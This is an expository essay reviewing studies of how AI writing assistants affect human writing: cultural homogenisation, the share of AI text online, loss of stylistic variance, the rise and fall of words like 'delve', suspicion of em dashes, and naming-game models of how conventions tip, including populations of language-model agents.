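Smart replies replace whole messages, while newer assistants complete sentences that the writer has begun. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how these completions affect people from different countries in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents. Each participant wrote three short pieces in English, about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a short email asking their boss for two weeks'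 leave.

GPT-4o suggested text to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random. Whenever they paused for a tenth of a second, up to ten words appeared in grey, which they could accept with the tab key. In an average task, the Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and the Americans 19%. GPT-4o's words made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. Both groups finished about a third faster than those without suggestions.

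To compare the pieces, Agarwal and colleagues turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a program computes so that similar texts get similar lists. They measured how close the Indian and American pieces were, then trained simple programs to tell from the embeddings which country a writer came from:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American pieces | 0.48 | 0.54 |
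| Correct guesses of country, all pieces | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses of country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The emails are the most informative because people seldom mention biryani or Christmas when asking for leave, so the program had to rely more on how they wrote. With suggestions, it was hardly more accurate than always answering "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time because 36 of the 65 writers were Indian. Better grammar doesn't explain the change, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

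Agarwal and colleagues also compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing. With assistance, the Indians moved about twice as far towards the Americans' unassisted style as the Americans moved towards the Indians'. The researchers conclude that the suggestions westernise Indian writing. A simpler explanation may be that both groups moved towards GPT-4o's style, which was closer to the Americans' to begin with. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

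However, few people gave up their own favourite festivals. Five of the 36 Indians with AI suggestions wrote about Christmas, nearly the same proportion as the three of 24 without them. The descriptions of festivals changed more. One unassisted writer described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps, while one with suggestions called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

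Some of the increase in similarity was inevitable, because the same model wrote about half of the text. The writers weren't asked to write anything without suggestions afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether their writing habits changed.

### How much of this text readers meet

In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how common AI-written text has become on the web. They took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. A detection program, Open Pangram, scored each page from 0 for human writing to 1 for AI writing, and they counted pages scoring at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI authorship or editing.

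The AI-detection program flagged 10% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot. Many of the others were older than ChatGPT, and among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%. That figure doesn't describe all new pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and they aren't a random sample. But Pew Research Center points out that Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% for newly published websites, using a different archive. The program flagged about 1% of pages even before ChatGPT, probably by mistake, but that is too few to explain the rise. In early 2026, it flagged over 9% of pages on .com sites and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

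Bestvater and colleagues also counted typical features of AI writing on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. These are the uses per 10,000 words:

| | 2023, first half | 2023, second half | 2025, first half | 2025, second half | 2026, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 48.4 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| 27 AI-favoured words and phrases | 11.9 | 21.4 | 24.8 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
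| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Compared with the first column, em dashes have nearly doubled, the listed words have more than doubled, and "it's not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled. But the first column is an unreliable baseline, because ChatGPT was only months old and few pages in those snapshots can have been new enough to qualify. From the second half of 2023 onwards, the listed words rose by only about a fifth, while em dashes became 2.7 times as common. So most of the increase in the listed words came early, and em dashes grew mainly after 2024. The list also includes everyday words such as "key" and "significant", which probably make up a large part of the total.

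These figures count text and say nothing about people's habits. Suppose people use the listed words 12 times per 10,000 words and always have, while models use them 52 times. If models write 35% of the text, the overall rate is

0.65 × 12 + 0.35 × 52 = 26

That is the rate Pew found in 2026, even though nobody in this invented case has changed how they write. The figures also don't measure what people read, because a page nobody opens counts as much as one with a million readers.

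### What happens to variation when models rewrite

A word can become more common without people's writing becoming more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues tested directly for a loss of variation, using more than 880,000 texts. They scored each text's complexity by averaging five features: four measures of vocabulary, such as how many words occur only once, and the average distance between grammatically connected words. They then calculated the variance of the scores, the average squared distance from the mean. A lower variance means the texts are more alike in complexity.

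In one experiment, they took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT, and had three models rewrite every one. They tried several instructions. These are the changes in variance for two of them:

| Model | Instruction | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Improve syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
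| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro | Improve syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Improve syntax and grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues report significant reductions in variance of 21% to 50%, though one comes to 18% on their rounded figures. Because variance uses squared distances, the texts' typical distance from the average falls by a smaller percentage, 29% when variance falls by 50% and 11% when it falls by 21%. The rewritten texts kept most of their meaning, judging by a comparison of embeddings.

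This is good evidence that these models usually make texts more similar in complexity when they rewrite each one with the same instruction. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones might behave differently.

Rewriting also made it harder to infer writers' traits from their texts. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict traits such as age group, personality and political party from the original texts. On the rewritten texts, the programs' scores fell by an average of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from guessing. The programs also became more likely to label a writer as older, male or a Democrat.

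A program trained only on original texts might miss clues to identity that survive in another form, so the drop doesn't prove that the clues were gone. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate program on the assisted essays. It still did worse, so their experiment is better evidence that differences between groups had shrunk.

### What happened in real collections

Sourati and colleagues also tracked the monthly variance in complexity across 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts, starting in 2018. After ChatGPT's release, the trend shifted downwards in all three collections. In the abstracts, variance was already falling and began to fall faster. In the news articles, it had been rising slightly but dropped immediately. In the Reddit stories, it declined only gradually.

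Next, they tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict the variance in later months. It did for the abstracts and Reddit, but not for the news articles. The Reddit and news tests each used the previous 20 months as predictors, which is a lot to estimate from about six years of monthly data. The Reddit result is therefore fragile, and the news test could easily have missed a real relationship. Even a reliable prediction wouldn't rule out another cause that affected both AI use and variance.

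The rewriting experiment doesn't show that a real collection of texts will become more uniform, because only some writers use a model. Suppose writers' complexity scores have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and a model's edits raise the mean to 12 and cut the variance to 0.5. If half of the writers use the model, the variance within the two groups averages 0.75, and the difference between their means adds 1. The total variance rises to 1.75, even though the edited texts have become more alike. If everyone uses the model, the variance falls to 0.5. A writing assistant can therefore make a collection more varied at first and more uniform later, as more writers adopt it.

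### Forty-four years of conference papers

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*. They analysed the full text of every paper they could obtain from CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers, from 1982 to 2026 (14,262 papers and about 115.5 million words). They say their results contradict Sourati and colleagues' claim that language models reduce linguistic diversity.

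Their main evidence is a measure of how long a text runs, on average, before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. It rose by 18.9% from the 2021–2023 conferences to the 2024–2026 ones, so papers were using a wider range of words. The variation in sentence length within papers stayed the same.

They also measured how much phrasing the papers shared. For each year, they repeatedly drew 25 papers at random, cut each to its first 2,000 words, and counted the four-word sequences that appeared in at least two of them. These made up about 0.39% of all distinct sequences from 2009 to 2020. The share rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then returned to 0.39% in 2026. An earlier version of the analysis produced a false trend because it counted the publisher's copyright notice as shared phrasing.

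Kosch and colleagues argue that chatbots did not start the change in CHI writing. The 2024 conference was the first that widely available chatbots could have affected, because researchers submitted their papers for it in September 2023. But the estimated turning point for long words is the 2021 conference, for which researchers submitted their papers in September 2020.

The timing looks different if the question is when most of the change happened:

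| | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length in letters | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 93.6 | 91.8 | 128.9 |
| Reading ease (lower is harder) | 32.3 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Words had grown only slightly longer by 2023, and vocabulary hadn't become more varied. Most of the change in all three rows came in the next three years. This fits Kosch and colleagues' view that chatbots sped up an existing trend towards denser prose. But the trend's earlier start is only weak evidence against a large effect of chatbots after 2023.

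The conference also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2026, and accepted many more papers about AI. The change in subject can't fully explain the change in writing, because a program could tell papers from before and after 2024 fairly well using only words like "of", "this" and "across", which have little to do with subject matter. The same method could barely separate papers from before and after 2014. "Of" became rarer as phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" gave way to "user interface adaptation".

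Kosch and colleagues also counted 17 words that Comas-Forgas and colleagues had identified as signs of AI writing. Eleven of them were more than twice as common in 2024 as in 2021–2022, but only six still were in 2026. "Delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. Papers quoting chatbots don't explain the 2024 peak in "delve", since the word was almost as common in papers that never mentioned language models (0.59) as in those that did (0.76).

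They think newer models stopped producing some of these words. They doubt that authors were avoiding those words, because authors kept using others on the list. That argument isn't strong, since an author trying to hide a chatbot's help would probably remove the notorious "delve" and leave "enhance".

Dash use increased later, from 1.2 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.1 in 2026, higher than in any earlier year. These figures come from a single conference, but dashes in Pew's web pages also increased most in the last two years.

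### Where the two studies actually disagree

Papers can become more alike even as the vocabulary within each one becomes more varied. Suppose four papers score 60, 80, 100 and 120 for variety of vocabulary, and a few years later four others score 105, 110, 115 and 120. The average has risen from 90 to 112.5, but the scores are much closer together. Kosch and colleagues would correctly report an increase in variety, and Sourati and colleagues would correctly report a decrease in variance. Something like this happened in Sourati and colleagues' collections, where the averages of the five features rose while their variance fell.

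So Kosch and colleagues' strongest result doesn't contradict Sourati and colleagues' main one. A direct test would measure how much the CHI papers differed from one another each year, which yearly medians can't show. The sentence rhythm results can't show this either, because Kosch and colleagues measured rhythm within each paper.

Their count of shared phrases compares papers with one another, and it is evidence against a lasting increase in uniformity at CHI. But a phrase counts the same whether two of the 25 papers use it or all of them do, so the measure could miss a few phrases becoming extremely common. Sourati and colleagues measure variance in complexity, and a fall in that variance doesn't show that people are using the same wording, because two texts can be equally complex without sharing any phrases.

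Another difference is that Sourati and colleagues used only the abstracts of research papers, which are short and heavily edited, while Kosch and colleagues used whole papers from one conference. It is quite possible that abstracts have become more alike and the rest of the text hasn't.

The rewriting experiment is the strongest evidence about causes, because its texts differed only in whether a model had rewritten them. The trends in Reddit stories, news articles and abstracts are weaker evidence, because they show only that variation declined after ChatGPT's release. The CHI papers show that academic prose was already getting denser, so chatbots did not cause all the recent changes in style.

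### Which parts of a text become alike

Texts can be worded similarly and still express different ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied wording and ideas separately in computer code, where they are easier to separate than in prose. Burtch used 61,565 programs that people had submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so Burtch could compare how they wrote their programs and, separately, what methods they used.

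Burtch found that after ChatGPT's release, programs in the same contest grew more alike in their wording, such as variable names, but found no significant change in how similar their methods were. The estimate for methods is too imprecise to rule out that they converged just as quickly, but a second measure, the number of distinct directions the programs covered, fell clearly for wording and not for methods.

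Burtch's explanation is that people tell the assistant which method they want and leave the details to it, so the details become alike. If prose works the same way, people who care about their argument but not their phrasing will keep their argument and use the model's phrasing. Those who also ask the model for an argument may get the same one as everyone else.

Contest submissions also became more uniform in their choice of seed, the starting number that lets other people reproduce the results of a program that uses random numbers. Any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

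Burtch calls this arbitrary choice a convention, but contestants gain nothing from choosing the same number as each other, and anyone who switches to 7 loses nothing. Near-total uniformity can therefore arise because people all accept the same default, even if they expect nothing of one another.

A model's influence also depends on how varied the writing was to begin with. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that AI rewrites of single news articles made coverage more varied where the existing articles were much alike, and less varied where they already differed. The rewrites left out details from the originals, so the greater variety didn't mean more information.

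### From common wording to expected wording

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modelled how far a shared assistant could push writers towards a single style. In the simplest version, the assistant's style *q* never changes, and each writer has a preferred style *r*. After repeated use, the writer settles at

(1 − *λ*)*r* + *λq*

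where *λ* is how strongly the writer conforms, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. For example, suppose two writers would like to use a construction 2 and 10 times per 10,000 words, and the assistant uses it 20 times. If *λ* is 0.5 for both, they settle at 11 and 15. Both now use it more, and the gap between them has halved from 8 to 4. However long they go on using the assistant, the gap doesn't close any further, because each is still pulled towards their own preference. In this version, writers who conform equally end up identical only if *λ* is 1 or they wanted the same style all along.

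Thejaswi and colleagues then model writers who choose how much to conform. Conforming makes a text clearer and more fluent, which benefits its author. Being distinctive also benefits other people, who can read more varied writing, but an author has no reason to consider this. Authors may therefore conform more than is best for everyone. The argument depends on how much people value variety in each other's writing, and the researchers tested their model only on simulated data.

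This choice could start a convention if authors adopt a model's style because they think reviewers expect it. But none of these studies asked writers what they thought their readers expected.

Readers may also react against AI wording. In Hohenstein and colleagues' first experiment, the more people thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative they rated that partner. Yet partners who actually used more smart replies got better ratings, because people were poor at detecting them (the correlation between guesses and actual use was only 0.22). If readers of emails and papers react similarly, writers have a reason to drop AI wording only when readers recognise it.

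## Which AI-favoured words fell back and which remained

In early 2024, many readers learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models were using it less. The word is therefore the closest thing so far to a natural test of lock-in, because people would have kept saying it if it had been locked in. By 2026, it was no more common in podcasts than it would have been without ChatGPT, and possibly less common.

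### The fall in speech and in abstracts

In the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, the gap between "delve" and its control peaked around the middle of 2024 and then closed. These are the average gaps for the last six months of their data, from November 2025 to April 2026:

| Type of podcast | Gap | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | −15% | −35% to +8% | 0.25 |
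| Education | −11% | −40% to +31% | 0.49 |
| Business | −30% | −50% to +3% | 0.07 |
| Not restricted to a category | −35% | −57% to −7% | 0.05 |
| Sports | −38% | −68% to +13% | 0.21 |

"Delve" was once 44% above its control in science and technology podcasts, but that increase has clearly gone. Whether the word is now rarer than it would otherwise have been is less clear. All five estimates are negative, but only the general sample's interval excludes zero. "Delve" never clearly rose in that sample, so its decline there can't just be the end of an earlier increase. The estimates also depend on the control still being accurate three years after the period the researchers fitted it to.

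Scientific abstracts followed a similar course. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of almost 1.3 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" started to fall after March and April 2024, soon after researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses. "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising, while "is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, kept falling. "Delve" also rose and fell in the CHI conference papers.

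### Avoidance or newer models

People may have begun to avoid words that had become known as signs of AI, or newer models may have stopped supplying them. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | If people avoided the words | If newer models stopped supplying them |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Use falls soon after a word becomes notorious, perhaps below its old level | Use drifts back towards its old level as people encounter the word less |
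| Edited text | Notorious words fall even while models still favour them | Any word the new model drops will fall, whether or not it is notorious |
| Timing | The fall follows the publicity | The fall follows the switch to a new model |

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a word fell back because authors avoided it or because developers trained it out of their models, since developers hear the same complaints as everyone else and may act on them. "Significant" doesn't help to settle this because it never became notorious, so neither authors nor developers had much reason to get rid of it.

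Geng and Trotta argue from the timing that the words declined because authors avoided them. Leiter and colleagues had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May 2024, after the decline had begun. Authors can also avoid AI-favoured words while still using a model. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", it used those words less but didn't eliminate them.

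But GPT-4o wasn't the first model to use "delve" less. In Yakura and colleagues' comparison of human abstracts with edited versions, the odds ratio for "delve" fell with each newer OpenAI model:

| Model | Release of the version tested | Odds ratio for "delve" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | November 2023 | about 380 |
| GPT-4-turbo | April 2024 | about 100 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 0.7 |

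This version of GPT-4-turbo came out on 9 April 2024, so some authors could have switched to a model with a weaker preference for "delve" in the month the decline began. Geng and Trotta don't report a statistical test of the turning point, and a difference of a month or two is hard to detect in monthly counts. Their argument makes GPT-4o an unlikely trigger, but it doesn't rule out other newer models.

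The odds ratios show how much a change of model alone could affect a word's frequency. Suppose one in every 1,000 human abstracts contains "delve". After editing, the share would be about 28% with GPT-3.5-turbo, 4% with GPT-4o and 0.07% with GPT-5. Authors who moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o and changed nothing else would have used "delve" far less than before, but still about 40 times as often as in the unedited abstracts. With GPT-5, which removes the word more often than it adds it, "delve" could fall below its original level in edited text even if no author was avoiding it.

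Speech is different because no model edits it. The fall in podcasts began more than a year before GPT-5, when the default free version of ChatGPT was GPT-4o, which still used "delve" much more than people did, so its users would have kept encountering the word. If ChatGPT used "delve" less, speakers might lose the habit, but they would have no reason to use the word less than they did before ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT avoids did not become less common in speech. A fall below the level before ChatGPT would therefore be good evidence that people were avoiding "delve". The podcast estimates suggest such a fall but do not establish it.

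The use of "showcase" suggests that models matter more in writing. Kosch and colleagues found that the word had returned to its old level in CHI papers by 2026, but it stayed above its control in science and technology podcasts. If people had been avoiding the word, it should have fallen in both. Newer models could explain the difference, because edited text changes as soon as the model does, while speakers keep their habits for longer.

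"Underscore", by contrast, kept rising in CHI papers, and *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that it was still rising in journal articles in 2025, after "delve" had started to fall. In speech, however, Yakura and colleagues found that "underscore" became less common relative to its control after ChatGPT's release, the only one of the 12 words with the clearest changes to do so. The increase in writing therefore probably comes more from models drafting and editing text than from people adopting the word. This is uncertain because podcasters and researchers are different groups, and people may write "underscore" without saying it.

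Newer models could explain most of the decline of "delve" in writing by 2026. In speech, the decline more plausibly comes from people avoiding the word, but the evidence for this is weaker.

### Whether the surviving words are locked in

"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still above their controls in the most recent podcasts. In written abstracts, the wider change persisted after a few famous words declined. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) analysed 1.8 million engineering articles and found that AI-favoured words as a group had risen 82% above their earlier trend, while comparable control words had not risen.

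This persistence is evidence of lock-in only if AI systems have stopped overusing the words, which may be true of some of them. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that earlier GPT models favoured, at least when it edits abstracts. But GPT-5 came out less than nine months before their podcast data ended, and speakers may have been using older models or those of other companies. A few months of continued use could also be just a habit that hasn't worn off yet.

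People may also have picked up the surviving words from each other's writing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* suggests that some authors, particularly in countries where English isn't the main language, may use words like "underscore" because they keep seeing them in papers and think they are acceptable. An AI-favoured word could become a convention of academic writing in this way, but the study offers such copying only as a possible explanation.

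Even if the words do outlast the models that spread them, they would probably not count as locked in, because people can easily stop using them, as the quick decline of "delve" suggests.

Models may also change their habits too quickly for many words to become established. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), from the marketing agency Graphite, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers do. Other habits have become prominent instead. Claude models make comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as human writers, and Gemini models use intensifiers 13 times as often. Graphite later added Claude Opus 5.5 to the comparison. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model's overall word choice is closer to people's than that of Opus 5, but that 2,548 words, phrases and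 sentence patterns still appear at least twice as often in its articles as in human ones on the same topics.

If developers remove a habit every year or two, people have less time to start expecting the wording from one another. But a pattern that nobody complains about, such as the frequent use of "significant", may stay in the models much longer and so have a better chance of spreading.

### Suspicion of the em dash

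AI can also create a convention against a form of writing. *Who will speak for the em dash?* (Crick, 2026) traces the belief that an em dash is a sign of AI to recruiters and LinkedIn users in late 2024. The nickname "ChatGPT hyphen" followed in March 2025.

Some writers have given up em dashes, or at least considered it. In *What the Em Dash Says About AI-assisted Writing* (2025), staff at the newsletter company Every discuss whether to stop using them in case readers think a machine wrote their articles. *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, an essay from McGill University's science office, describes students and researchers getting used to a "dashless existence".

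Their worry is reasonable. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* describes how a Reddit user accused the journalist Bryan Vance of using AI because of his dashes, though he had not used it. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that in May 2026 social media users made the same accusation against Nike over a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. Besides the dash, that post contained the words "This isn't just history", which also resemble AI writing.

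These are individual cases, but dashes became more common overall while the suspicion was spreading. Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, counted unspaced em dashes, which are unusual in American press writing, in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. The rate stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 0.22 in 2025. It nearly doubled even among the 224 offices that published in every year, so newly elected members don't explain the increase, although new staff might.

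Czuma treats the result as exploratory because it failed a check set in advance. After the program had removed the standard headers, about 5% of the releases still had a dash near the start, which was above the 2% limit. But that share was the same in 2024 and 2025, so it can't easily explain the jump.

Medical preprints show a similar rise in em dashes. According to *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, about 4% had one in their discussion section in 2023, 8% in 2024, 20% in 2025 and 21% in the first four months of 2026.

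So notoriety alone didn't make the dash rarer. This partly supports the view that models drove the fall of "delve" in writing, since several models still used dashes heavily after the suspicion had spread. Some writers may still have avoided dashes, but AI-edited text may have added more than they removed. Among the 2025 preprints, 32% of those that declared AI use contained a dash, compared with 20% of the rest. Authors who declare AI use have less reason to delete its dashes, but they may also have relied on it more.

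### How avoidance could become locked in

Linguists call it "enregisterment" when people come to hear a set of features as typical of a certain kind of speaker. In *Sounds Like a Machine*, Linguist in the Wild (2026) applies the term to AI writing and points out that once people make the association, they start to imitate, mock, police or avoid the features.

Avoiding the dash becomes a convention if writers avoid it because they expect readers to hold its use against them, and readers hold its use against them because they expect human writers to avoid it. This avoidance could reinforce itself. Suppose AI writes 300 of every 1,000 articles, and a dash appears in 40% of those and 20% of the 700 human articles. AI then wrote 120 of the 260 articles with a dash, or 46%. If half of the people who use dashes stop using them, AI's share rises to 120 of 190, or 63%. A dash is then stronger evidence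 of AI, which gives the remaining human users more reason to stop.

Now suppose that developers train their models to use dashes in only 2% of articles. Only 6 of the 76 articles with a dash (8%) are then AI-written, so a dash is evidence that a person wrote the article. Readers who haven't noticed the change might still treat it as a sign of AI. Any writer who started using dashes again would risk being accused of using AI, even though everyone might be better off if the suspicion ended. Avoiding dashes would have outlasted its original cause and become risky to stop, so it would meet both parts of the test of lock-in.

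AI models have begun to use fewer em dashes. Graphite found that GPT-6 Astra uses them 88% less often than human writers did before ChatGPT, and Franzen reports a 99% drop for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 came out only in September 2026, so it is too early to tell whether readers will stop treating the dash as a sign of AI writing.

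## How a convention spreads through a population and resists change

A writer who is alone in going back to em dashes takes a risk that would disappear if most writers went back at once. How firmly a convention holds therefore depends on how many people would have to abandon it at the same time, and a simple payoff calculation gives a first estimate of that number.

### When switching pays

Suppose everyone uses word A, and a rival word, B, is slightly better. Two people who both say A get 1 each, two who both say B get 1.2 each, and a mismatch gives them nothing. If a share *q* of someone's partners use B, that person can expect 1 − *q* from saying A and 1.2*q* from saying B. Switching pays when

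1.2*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/2.2, which is about 45%

If 40% of partners already use the better word, everyone else is still better off using the worse one. Above 45%, switching is the better choice, and each person who switches raises that share for the others, which gives them more reason to switch too.

Now suppose a chatbot takes part in a share *s* of each person's conversations, while all the people still use A. If the chatbot always uses B, *s* takes the place of *q*, and a person does better by switching to B when *s* is above 45%. If the chatbot instead copies its user's word, someone who says A matches every partner and gets 1 each time, while someone who says B matches only the chatbot and gets 1.2*s* on average. Switching is then better only when 1.2*s* is more than 1, so *s* has to exceed 83%, which makes the existing word much harder to displace.

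These figures are an illustration. They assume that people use the same word with everybody, value a match with a chatbot as highly as one with a person, and look no further than their next conversation. They also assume that a mismatch is worthless, which is rarely true of ordinary synonyms. If each partner gets *m* from a mismatch, the threshold is (1 − *m*)/(2.2 − 2*m*) for the stubborn chatbot and (1 − *m*)/(1.2 − *m*) for the mirroring one:

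| | A mismatch is worth 0 | A mismatch is worth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot always uses B | 45% | 17% |
| Chatbot mirrors its user | 83% | 20% |

When people understand both words, a slightly better new word needs little help to spread, and the chatbot's policy hardly matters. If the new word is only as good as the old one, the threshold with a stubborn chatbot stays at 50% whatever *m* is. But if *m* is 0.95, the disadvantage of switching too early is so small that liking the sound of the new word could make up for it.

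People can also say B to a chatbot and A to their colleagues. If they kept the two completely separate, using chatbots wouldn't change how they spoke to each other. The "sofa" and "couch" experiment suggests they don't, since participants used the chatbot's words in descriptions meant for another person.

### The naming game

The calculation assumes people know what share of their partners use each word, but real speakers know only the conversations they have had. The naming game models how a population can reach agreement under that limitation. *The Emergence of Consensus* (Baronchelli, 2017) sets out its standard rules. Each simulated agent starts with an empty list of names for the same object. At every step, the program randomly picks a speaker and a hearer. The speaker uses a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the name is new to the hearer, the hearer adds it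 to its own list. If the hearer already has it, both agents delete every other name.

At first many names compete, and then one quickly takes over, although no agent is trying to make the whole group agree. The reason is easiest to see with two names, A and B. Suppose an agent that knows only A meets an undecided agent, which knows both. If the agent that knows only A speaks, both end up with only A. If the undecided agent speaks, it uses A half the time, with the same result, and B the other half, which leaves both agents with both names. So the undecided agent ends up with only A three times in four. Undecided agents meet members of the larger faction more often, so that faction grows, and in a large population it always wins.

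In a simpler model called the voter model, an agent copies a random neighbour, so a single encounter is enough to convert it. A name used by 30% of agents has a 30% chance of taking over. In the naming game, an agent needs at least two encounters to switch from name A to name B, which gives an established name some protection.

Once every agent has the same name, the rules alone cannot change it, but a committed minority can. This is a group that keeps using one convention whatever others do. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) found that such a group wins over the rest quickly once it makes up about 10% of the population. Above that threshold, the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. Below it, the time grows exponentially with population size, so a smaller minority would eventually win, but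 in a large population that could take too long to happen in practice.

In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) found the same kind of threshold in a wider family of naming games, but there the threshold varies more. According to Baronchelli, it ranges from 10% to 40% when agents differ in how committed they are.

### The experiment with people

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, the program paired the members at random, and both partners typed a name for the face at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost it if the names differed. They saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon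 settled on one name.

The researchers then added confederates who used the same new name in every round. In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the players, and on average 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other players in each group adopted the new name. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name spread to most players only in the group with the extra one.

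Players earned the same amount for matching on either name, so a player who knew what everyone was doing would have switched only when the new name reached 50%. Centola and colleagues attribute the lower figure to people's limited memory. In their model, players choose the name that would have earned them the most with their recent partners, and a memory of 9 to 13 rounds fitted the players' behaviour well.

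If 25% of players use the new name, the chance that at least 7 of a player's last 12 partners used it is about 1.4%. If 15% use it, the chance is about 0.07%, twenty times smaller. A few players meet such a majority by chance and switch to the new name, and each switch makes it more likely that other players will meet one too. With a 25% minority, players switch faster than they change back.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their players had no attachment to the name and had a financial reason to match each other. The model's threshold rises when people have longer memories, though it stays well below half. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point.

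Ten groups is a small sample, and the game penalized mismatches much more harshly than ordinary conversation does. The researchers also didn't remove the confederates to see whether the new name would last. The payoffs give good reason to expect it would, because once players match each other on the new name, anyone who goes back to the old one loses money.

### Groups of model agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, replaced the people with copies of a language model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with about 70 billion parameters. A typical group had 24 agents, which chose from ten letters of the alphabet. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt included these scoring rules and the agent's last five rounds, but did not mention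 a larger group.

All four models reached a consensus, three of them within about 15 rounds. Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached a consensus, at a similar speed.

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, even though the letters were interchangeable. The program shuffled the list for every agent, so the letters' position can't explain this. The agents' initial preferences can't explain all of it either. When Ashery and colleagues offered Llama 3.1 only Q and M, agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56.3% of the time.

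The bias came from how the model reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times with no clear lesson, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Each choice of M makes it slightly more common, so later agents meet it more often and the group ends up on M. A developer who tested agents one at a time, before they had any history, would not detect this bias.

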